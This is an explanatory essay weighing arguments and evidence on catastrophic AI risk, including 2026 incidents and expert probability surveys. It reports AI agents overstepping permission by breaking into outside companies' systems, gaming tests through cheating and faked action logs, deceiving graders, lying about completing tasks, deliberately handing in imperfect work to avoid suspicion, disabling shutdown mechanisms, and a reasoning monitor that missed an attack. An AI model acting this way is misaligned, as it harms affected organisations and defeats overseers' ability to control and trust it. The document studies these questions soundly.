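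These findings are compatible, because AI can greatly speed up researchers who still decide what to try while being poor at deciding that itself. After 2026 it is hard to maintain that AI can't accelerate AI research, but a doubter can still reasonably deny that AI is close to doing the research alone. Forecasts of superintelligence within a year or two depend heavily on AI being close to that point. The skeptics have also become less dismissive. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announces a new research organisation that has measuring progress towards self-improvement as one of its main tasks.

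### Could people contain a system they can't trust?

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep even very capable AI from gaining power by putting defences around it. In their example of email fraud, a model can't detect whether a persuasive email it is asked to write is for marketing or theft, so training it to refuse won't solve the problem. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training stop many such attacks, whether a person or a model wrote the message. Companies can similarly contain an untrustworthy AI system by giving it only the access it needs, monitoring what it does and making its actions reversible.

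They also expect companies to want these defences, since badly controlled systems make mistakes that cost money. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks. They admit that this pattern didn't hold for social media, because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm hurt someone than that a car did.

The AI Futures Project values such controls while AI is near human level, but doubts they would hold against a superintelligence. It compares the problem to espionage, where good passwords keep out ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency also has to make sure its own staff aren't working for the enemy. On this view, containment gives us more time, but safety ultimately depends on building systems that have no motive to fight us.

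In 2026, OpenAI agents got onto the internet during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that known control methods would have prevented this and that OpenAI had not used them. They think alignment alone can't prevent such incidents, and that an extra dollar does more good spent on control. If the system's own good behaviour is the only safeguard, one failure in training is enough to remove it. They don't claim control is solved, and they say it will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it.

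They also admit that they paid too little attention to what could go wrong while companies develop and test a model, underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The last mistake seriously weakens their original case, which depended on good defences existing and people using them, because a leading AI company failed to use the defences it had.

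The sceptics' best remaining point is that people noticed the agents' bad behaviour. The agents were still far from able to do serious harm, they hid their actions poorly, and the public reacted fiercely. This is what we would expect if dangerous behaviour appears early enough for people to correct it. But a system good enough at hiding wouldn't appear in the record, so clumsy failures can't show that every failure will be clumsy.

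### Would an AI system's aims be that bad?

In a famous thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips takes over the world to get more metal. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system that foolish would never get the chance. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off. Organisations give machines important work only after the machines have done well at less important work. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that training a system to maximise one score over a long period can give it strange aims, as with the boat that went in circles. But they expect most systems trained this way to be useless before they are dangerous.

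This answers the paperclip story well, but it doesn't do much to address the worry about systems that know when people are testing them. A system that understands what its owner wants may behave well only while the owner is watching. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. They argue that better AI will also be better at detecting deception, and that developers can examine a model's inner workings, which an employer can't do with an employee. The disagreement is therefore about whether detection will improve as fast as deception. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that models are becoming harder to interpret as they become more intelligent, and that companies in a race have reasons to release them anyway.

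Even if hardly any aims would be best served by a world with humans in it, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim, we can't infer from that which aim training will produce. Nearly all strings of letters are gibberish, but a language model rarely writes gibberish, because training doesn't choose strings at random. Similarly, most possible aims could be fatal to us, and training on human writing and human judgements could still usually produce one that isn't.

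Defenders of the claim need evidence about training itself. They have some, because the boat and the robot hand both learned to do something nobody wanted. Those cases show that training can have unintended results, but not how far a more capable system's values would be from the intended ones, or how much harm a small error would do. People disagree about what matters and often behave selfishly, yet almost all of them object to killing everyone. A system with values about as flawed as people's might be unfair or corrupt without causing human extinction.

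Almost no human has had the chance to rule everyone else without needing them, and those who came closest often behaved terribly. This makes a near miss more worrying, but it doesn't bring back the near-certainty.

### Could AI actually kill everyone?

Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. A virus would have to reach remote islands, polar research stations and submarines, and kill the people there before they could isolate themselves. Even a smaller biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay of May 2026 points out. Each requirement gives people a chance to prevent the attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

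Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has a more general argument against catastrophe, which *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs from a podcast interview. He argues that new technologies have always led people to invent countermeasures, and that breakthroughs in AI spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. If an AI system tried to manipulate you, he argues, your own AI assistant would filter it out, much as an email program filters spam. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, replies that people learn from failures in cybersecurity because they survive them, but would get no second chance after extinction.

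*AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a biological catastrophe doesn't require a disobedient AI system, because AI could help a human attacker design the pathogen. That possibility makes millions of deaths easier to imagine, but it does little to explain how the last survivors would die.

Killing everyone would be difficult in practice, which is a good reason to lower one's estimate of the probability of extinction. It is a much weaker reason to lower the estimate for existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, because AI systems that had already taken control wouldn't need to kill anyone quickly, or at all. The alignment researcher who thought disempowerment much more likely than extinction could accept this whole objection and lower only their estimate for extinction.

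### Can anyone test the claim?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled whether it would. They think nuclear war is different because its probability reflects the unpredictability of events, which more measurement won't remove.

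They also argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe. Insurers can use records of past car accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but AI catastrophe has neither a record nor a precise model. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement and vary by orders of magnitude, as they did among Carlsmith's reviewers.

The AI Futures Project replies that being very unsure whether something is safe is no reason to act as though it is. It says forecasts of nuclear war are similarly uncertain. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. The group also gives the example of early March 2020, when some people did not worry about the new coronavirus because predictions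 of a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions.

That reply answers the charge that AI risk is "speculative", but if forecasts of nuclear war are also shaky, that doesn't make the AI forecasts any more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor's asteroid comparison doesn't justify ignoring the problem either. Nobody thought astronomers should stop watching YR4 because its chance of impact might be 0%, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want more funding for research on AI's risks.

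A sharper complaint is that the argument can explain any evidence, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. If an AI system behaves badly, that confirms the danger, and if it behaves well, it may be hiding its aims. Defenders can address this by saying in advance what would count against the argument. They could predict that models will behave worse when they believe nobody is watching, or that some kinds of training will make them seek power, and then accept the results. Nobody can safely test the argument directly by building a misaligned superintelligence and seeing whether it overpowers humanity, so people have to rely on smaller tests, and they will disagree about how much those tests reveal about superintelligence.

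Koçak and colleagues offer some hope that evidence could narrow the disagreement. They used language models to extract 209 conclusions about existential risk from podcast interviews, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The two sides differed mainly about what causes what and what will happen next, and rarely about present facts or whether extinction would be bad. Such beliefs can change as events unfold, although the most important forecasts may be proved right or wrong too late to help.

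### Does the worry distract from present harms?

Koçak and colleagues note that some advocates of responsible AI development call existential risk a diversion from nearer problems such as lost jobs and misinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to think the nearer problems matter more. If AI is a normal technology, the harm will come mostly from people and organisations using it for their own ends, for example to spy on citizens, entrench discrimination or concentrate wealth. They expect these harms to be extremely serious but probably not existential.

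The charge of distraction could be correct without making an existential catastrophe any less likely. To show that worrying about existential risk does harm, critics would need evidence that it takes money or political effort from other problems. It might instead bring more attention to AI as a whole. Some measures also help with both existential risk and other problems. Protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents and securing hospitals against hackers would all be worthwhile even if the chance of extinction were zero.

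Someone choosing a job does face a trade-off, though, because a year spent studying deceptive AI can't also be spent on surveillance law.

### What the objections do to the probability

Suppose a doubter treats Carlsmith's first two premises as certain, which raises his total to about 10%. The doubter also finds the replies about aims and outside defences partly convincing, and halves his figures for the third and fifth premises, to 20% each. The total is then

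1 × 1 × 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.95 ≈ 0.025, or about 2.5%.

The doubter would have to be far more confident in these objections to reach an estimate of one in a million, and the hacking incidents of 2026 make it hard to be that confident in companies' defences.

Slow adoption and slow self-improvement would mainly delay the danger. Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and a takeover risk of around 10% in that time. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence at one in thirty, but agrees with him about everything else, would put that year's risk at about 1%. The rest of the risk moves to later years, though some of it may disappear if people use the delay to improve their methods and pass laws. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what will come after the world they describe.

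Some critics object that nobody can estimate the risk. If they are right, Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident in being nearly certain of disaster, and so is a doubter who says the chance is practically zero.

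## What has the behaviour of AI systems shown so far?

As far as anyone knows, no AI system has tried to take over the world, so the evidence about whether one might comes from less extreme behaviour. According to the argument for power-seeking, training will sometimes give systems aims nobody chose, and systems will behave better when they think someone is checking. Researchers can look for both in today's systems, and in 2026 they could also study several break-ins that nobody had planned as experiments.

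### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret piece of text. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to isolate from each other and from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face's live systems.

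Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Those made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages on a shared internal server. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

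Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret text without doing the task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and concluded that the scorer would read their working and fail any agent that had cheated. They set out to fool the scorer and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 gave finding this information as one of their reasons, although an AI model classified the reasons and the researchers had no time to check its work closely. In fact, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read their working, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the text they already had.

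The agents mostly knew they had no permission. One wrote in its reasoning that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher to ask for access to data. But such reservations rarely changed what the agents did. None of them alerted a human, and in about 1,300 records the researchers found between three and six agents that considered doing so.

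Some of this is more worrying than the word "cheating" suggests. Agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others. They also built tools to fake the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contain faked entries, though the ones the researchers found were small and obvious tests. The agents aimed to deceive an automated scorer and seldom showed any interest in deceiving people. Wijk and colleagues are careful about how much they can rule out, partly because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and that model had taken part in the attack.

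OpenAI (2026) first described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. In a later technical report, it looked for the cause in training. It found that cheating and probing off-limits parts of the computer system had both become more common during training runs behind the main model, because both sometimes earned a reward. The same fault had led the boat to drive in circles, but these models were capable of breaking into a company.

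People made mistakes too. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages at the time. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

The test conditions were also unusual. An unreleased research model did about 95% of the work, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards that are in the versions its customers use. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the tendency to attack outside systems fell by up to a hundredfold.

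### Anthropic's changing account of its own incidents

The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

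Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. It recognised the company was real and carried on. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, realised it was real, and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

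In July, Anthropic said these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed them to both operational security and the models' reasoning. By September, the company had found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then published a longer assessment, admitting that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

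Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, after editing what it could see to make the internet look more obviously real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it behaved in much the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence well enough when it wasn't in the middle of a task that depended on misinterpreting it.

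Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also names a second fault, recklessness, in which a model continues its task even when that could cause harm. The research model that stopped may have done so by chance, since it continued attacking in most of the reruns.

The September account deserves more trust than the July one, because it rests on experiments and makes Anthropic's own product look worse. A doubter who read only the July account could fairly have concluded that someone had left access open and a confused program had used it, but the September experiments make that explanation hard to maintain. The bad news has limits, since each run involved a single copy of Claude, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no aim beyond winning the exercise.

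### Cheating, and what models learn from being marked

The pattern seen at OpenAI, where impossible tasks led to cheating, had already appeared elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's May 2026 finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". AI companies report much lower rates. Wiblin, who presented the findings for 80,000 Hours, explains that cheating becomes very common only when a task is extremely hard or impossible. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the previous model and 10% for the one before that.

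Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe will therefore see little of this. But companies want to give AI systems the kind of long, difficult work where cheating is common and people can't easily check the result.

Cheating could be a collection of bad habits that developers can remove one at a time, or models might be learning something more general, which is to do whatever gets a high score. It is hard to tell which explanation is right. It is also hard to tell whether a model is following its developers' intentions or the grader, the automated process that scores its work. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, both kinds of model act the same way, just as a system in a maze can act the same way whether it is following the exits or the green arrows.

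Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't complete the work without it.

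The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so more training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The late version broke the promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so they hadn't taught it to lie.

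The same thing happened with choices that don't matter, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. When the documents set users against leaders, or either against the law, the results changed much less from version to version. This makes it unlikely that later versions were just better at absorbing documents.

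The study tested o3, which is now an old model, in versions that customers never used, and the trend was weak on some of the coding tests. Trying to get a high score is also very different from trying to rule people. But the study is good evidence for Christiano's complaint that training rewards scoring well rather than helping people. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward it loses that reason when nobody is grading it.

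### Does training in good behaviour carry over?

Companies train their models to behave better, and this sometimes works even in situations quite unlike the training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test made of fictional dilemmas then fell to roughly zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training on examples that closely resembled the test was less useful, because it raised test scores without improving the models' results in separate audits.

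Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that training on the right material can generalize, at least in older models and on one test, but that another kind of training didn't. Lindsey was describing what often happens, which is probably a better guide to the models people use.

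After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated copy of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published its software. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. That is a big improvement, but 30% would be an alarming rate in a system connected to anything important. Anthropic never found a single cause for the biased reasoning, although more alignment training reduced it on a separate test.

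### What nobody has reported

Nobody has reported an AI system that kept pursuing its own aim across unrelated tasks for months, or that tried, unprompted and outside an artificial test, to end people's control over it. In a June summary of its findings, METR (2026) said it knew of no agents outside artificial scenarios "taking egregious actions to gain long-term power". The investigations of the July incidents didn't find any either.

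The OpenAI agents did seek power in a more limited sense. They stole passwords and took control of servers because these might help them cheat, and 66 of the 100 agents in the sample showed a broader interest in acquiring shared infrastructure or credentials. Agents with many different tasks wanted the same kind of access, as instrumental convergence predicts, but they wanted it for a test score. The agent that had organised much of the cheating research lost interest in Hugging Face when the break-in seemed to offer no way to get its task passed. A system that valued power for its own sake, or for some distant purpose, would have had reason to keep that access.

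In some tests, models have disabled the mechanism for shutting them down because shutting down would have stopped them from finishing a task. This too fits the argument, although researchers had built the situation to see what would happen.

The absence of anything worse should be at least slightly reassuring, because everyone who worries about AI would have treated a plot against humans in the July records as strong confirmation of their fears. 80,000 Hours warns against taking much comfort from this absence, since dangerous long-term aims might appear only in more capable systems, which could also hide them better. The warning has some merit, as an agent whose run ends after a few days has little use for lasting power.

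### Why test results can mislead

Christiano warned that a model may recognise when it is being tested, which can make it look safer than it is. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that reasoned it should side with users because graders would reward that. They also cite an Anthropic case in which a model got hold of the answers to a task and deliberately handed in imperfect work, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

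Testers can also fail to think of the right situation to test. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so its tests before release did not reveal the risk. Monitoring can miss problems too. Anthropic ran a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, on records of the incidents. It would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

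An absence of known incidents can mislead in the same way. In a March review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But an early version of the same model had broken into outside systems in January, and Anthropic didn't discover this until August, seven months later. METR's conclusion may well be right, since the incident was far from a catastrophe and didn't involve the released version.

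Other tests make models look more dangerous than they are. Researchers often give a model an impossible task, remove its safeguards and let it work for far longer than a customer would. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A person who shoots someone in a video game hasn't shown any willingness to commit murder. Anthropic therefore doesn't know how much it can infer from the 30% figure about how the models would behave in the real world.

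After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as the four. This apparently tiny rate means little unless we know how many of those runs gave a model both an open connection and a reason to misuse it.

### A security problem or an alignment problem?

Many security experts think these incidents are a familiar kind of problem. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, said that recent incidents "have generally been security incidents", as Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Dinaburg doesn't predict what later systems will do, and he grants that alignment looks much harder than his own work. But if the immediate danger is that agents get into systems they shouldn't touch, he thinks better security may be the more achievable place to start.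 Kapoor and Narayanan's case for known control methods supports this view, and Anthropic believes its own incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been properly sealed off.

Treating the incidents as security failures explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next. Better security would not correct the behaviour of agents that misuse their access. Hubinger and Coxon think this behaviour could end in catastrophe, and Coxon gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons for speaking out. The security explanation also fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic had left a connection open by mistake, while OpenAI's agents defeated controls meant to contain them.

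The two sides largely agree about what happened in July but expect different things from more capable models. Those who see the incidents as a security problem expect serious ones to become rare once companies seal their test systems and monitor them properly, and to stay rare as models improve. Those who see an alignment problem expect each fix to cover only the failures people have already seen, and the behaviour to return in forms that are harder to detect. A fall in the number of recorded incidents wouldn't show which side is right, because it could mean either that controls are working or that models are hiding more.

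A better test would remove the circumstances that make the July behaviour easier to excuse. Researchers would give a model, with its usual safeguards in place, an ordinary task that it can finish, clear limits and every reason to think the setting is real. They would also leave open a way to gain access or avoid correction that does not help with the task. If models used it, especially if they did so across unrelated tasks and hid it from people, nobody could blame an impossible exam or a badly sealed test. If several generations of stronger models did not use it, and researchers found no sign in their inner workings that they suspected a test, the alignment researchers' interpretation would be much weaker. The main difficulty would be making the setting convincing without putting real systems at risk.

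## How likely do experts and forecasters think it is?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity run from well under 1% to well over 25%. People who work on the danger tend to give the highest figures, and generalists with a good record of predicting ordinary events tend to give the lowest. Some of the gap arises because the estimates cover different disasters. In two of the main studies from 2026, researchers asked only about disasters that most of humanity could survive.

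### The newest estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, regularly surveys a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, which it introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive (over 800 million) within five years. The experts gave separate answers for a slow scenario, in which AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030, and a fast one, in which it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical work.

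According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance in the slow future at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the fast future, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. Based on these figures, the overall chance by 2100 would be 6% if the two futures were equally likely and nothing in between were possible.

Because an event that killed everyone within five years would count toward these numbers, they are an upper bound on the probability of sudden extinction, but not on that of permanent disempowerment.

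The forecasters agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act before a larger one happened, which is close to the question behind Carlsmith's fifth premise. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range predictions. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

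The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. One plane crash caused by AI would qualify, so these figures are almost no help in estimating how likely AI is to end humanity.

Another large study had a similar problem with the word "catastrophic". For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 272 specialists in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can change their minds. The specialists gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new precautions. The highest figure,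 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, and covered harm caused by the system itself or by a person using it.

But harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina would have met the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues admit that the thresholds may not be equivalent, since a permanent dictatorship gets the same rating as a million deaths, and that the specialists may have had different harms in mind.

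Another reason to treat the figures cautiously is that the specialists gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with sensible precautions. The full list, in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, includes exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups than for others, and 5% seems very high for either of those. Perhaps the specialists read "catastrophic" broadly, or perhaps they were reluctant to put almost none of their probability on the top step of a five-step scale.

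In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk asked about the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median estimate was 25%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, so the estimates include risks from nuclear war and other dangers besides AI. Respondents disagreed about what disempowerment means. One would not count a world run by AI systems if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction alone below 10% but thought disempowerment quite likely.

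### What AI researchers in general think

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Grace and her colleagues asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. According to the later journal version, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

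Katja Grace, who leads these surveys for AI Impacts, ran another in 2024. In *FAQ*, a defence of her methods, she promised the results soon. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers for comparison. It asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the same question. Their answers add little independent evidence, because the models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal of argument about this risk.

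A University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers, conducted in the summer of 2024, seems at first to contradict the 5% median. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 3% of replies to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned existential risk. Malicious use came up in 11%, other misuse in 10%, misinformation in 9% and jobs in 7%. In a separate question, 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

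The two results are compatible. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud, because fraud is already happening. The 3% is also a narrow count, since O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about alignment and control (4%) and about human disempowerment (1%) separately. Their survey does show that extinction isn't what most AI researchers worry about most, so the 5% median doesn't mean that the field is alarmed. Even among researchers who thought AGI inevitable, only about 5% named existential risk or alignment.

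### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. 80,000 Hours reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The AI experts' figure comes from only 29 people. Some superforecasters answered zero, and their highest answer was about 100 billion times their lowest answer above zero.

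The two groups were closer, in relative terms, on disasters short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, for all causes by 2100, the experts gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction, while the superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. The experts thought extinction about a third as likely as catastrophe, and the superforecasters thought it a ninth as likely. Much of their disagreement was about whether a catastrophe would go on to kill everyone.

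Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if the participants had been carefully weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially when they can't be proven wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

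The table groups the estimates by the outcome people were judging. All are medians except the 21.5%, which is a mean, and high individual answers can pull a mean up.

| Who answered | Extinction | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Lesser catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | | |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | | |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | | 5%, no deadline | |
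| AI safety and existential risk leaders, 2026 | | 25% by 2100, from any cause | |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow (Forecasting Research Institute) | | | 2% by 2100 that AI kills over 10% of people |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is fast (Forecasting Research Institute) | | | 10% by 2100 that AI kills over 10% of people |
| Specialists, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | | | 21.5% by 2030 for harm such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses |

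### How much the wording matters

Grace and her colleagues gave each researcher one of three versions of their extinction question, chosen at random. The plain version and a version limited to the next 100 years both had a median answer of 5%. The third asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and its median was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Mentioning a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

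The 2022 tournament's organisers found a much bigger effect when they tested their questions on the public. They first mentioned some rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The typical answer was nearly a million times lower than when they asked for a percentage. It's hard to say which answer is better, because asking for a percentage may discourage people from giving numbers far below 1%, while mentioning lightning may push them towards tiny ones. Most of these people can't have had a settled probability in mind beforehand.

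Grace doesn't think the same problem undermines the AI researchers' 5%, because someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. That is a good reply to the claim that 5% is just a clumsy way of writing "almost never". But it doesn't show that 5% is accurate, and Grace herself calls experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable. She thinks the survey is useful mainly because it refutes the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

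Some researchers object to the question itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective and that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered the questions but later regretted it, because they included no mechanism for extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a single probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. They asked an open question, which avoids this problem but doesn't measure how likely respondents think extinction is.

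### Who chooses to answer

People who think AI is harmless are unlikely to spend a career making it safe, so a survey of safety leaders will produce high estimates. Self-selection can have a very large effect even among people with no professional stake. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports estimates from the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, who were asked beforehand nearly the same question that AI researchers answered in 2023. The audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%, and the medians were about 50% and 5%. The difference can't all be attributed to self-selection, because the organisers had slightly changed the wording and AI had improved in the meantime, but people who choose to attend such an event are still a poor guide to what everyone else thinks.

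Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem in a less obvious form. In 2023, only about 15% of the people Grace invited took part. Half of the participants put the risk at 5% or more, so the answers alone show only that 7% or 8% of everyone invited held that view. To conclude more, we need a reason to think the people who didn't respond would have answered similarly.

Grace has several checks on whether people worried about AI were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and most respondents received about $50, which should have attracted some people with no interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so sceptics didn't leave in large numbers when extinction came up. The most convincing check is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects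 of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which can't have been produced by campaigners rushing to fill in the survey.

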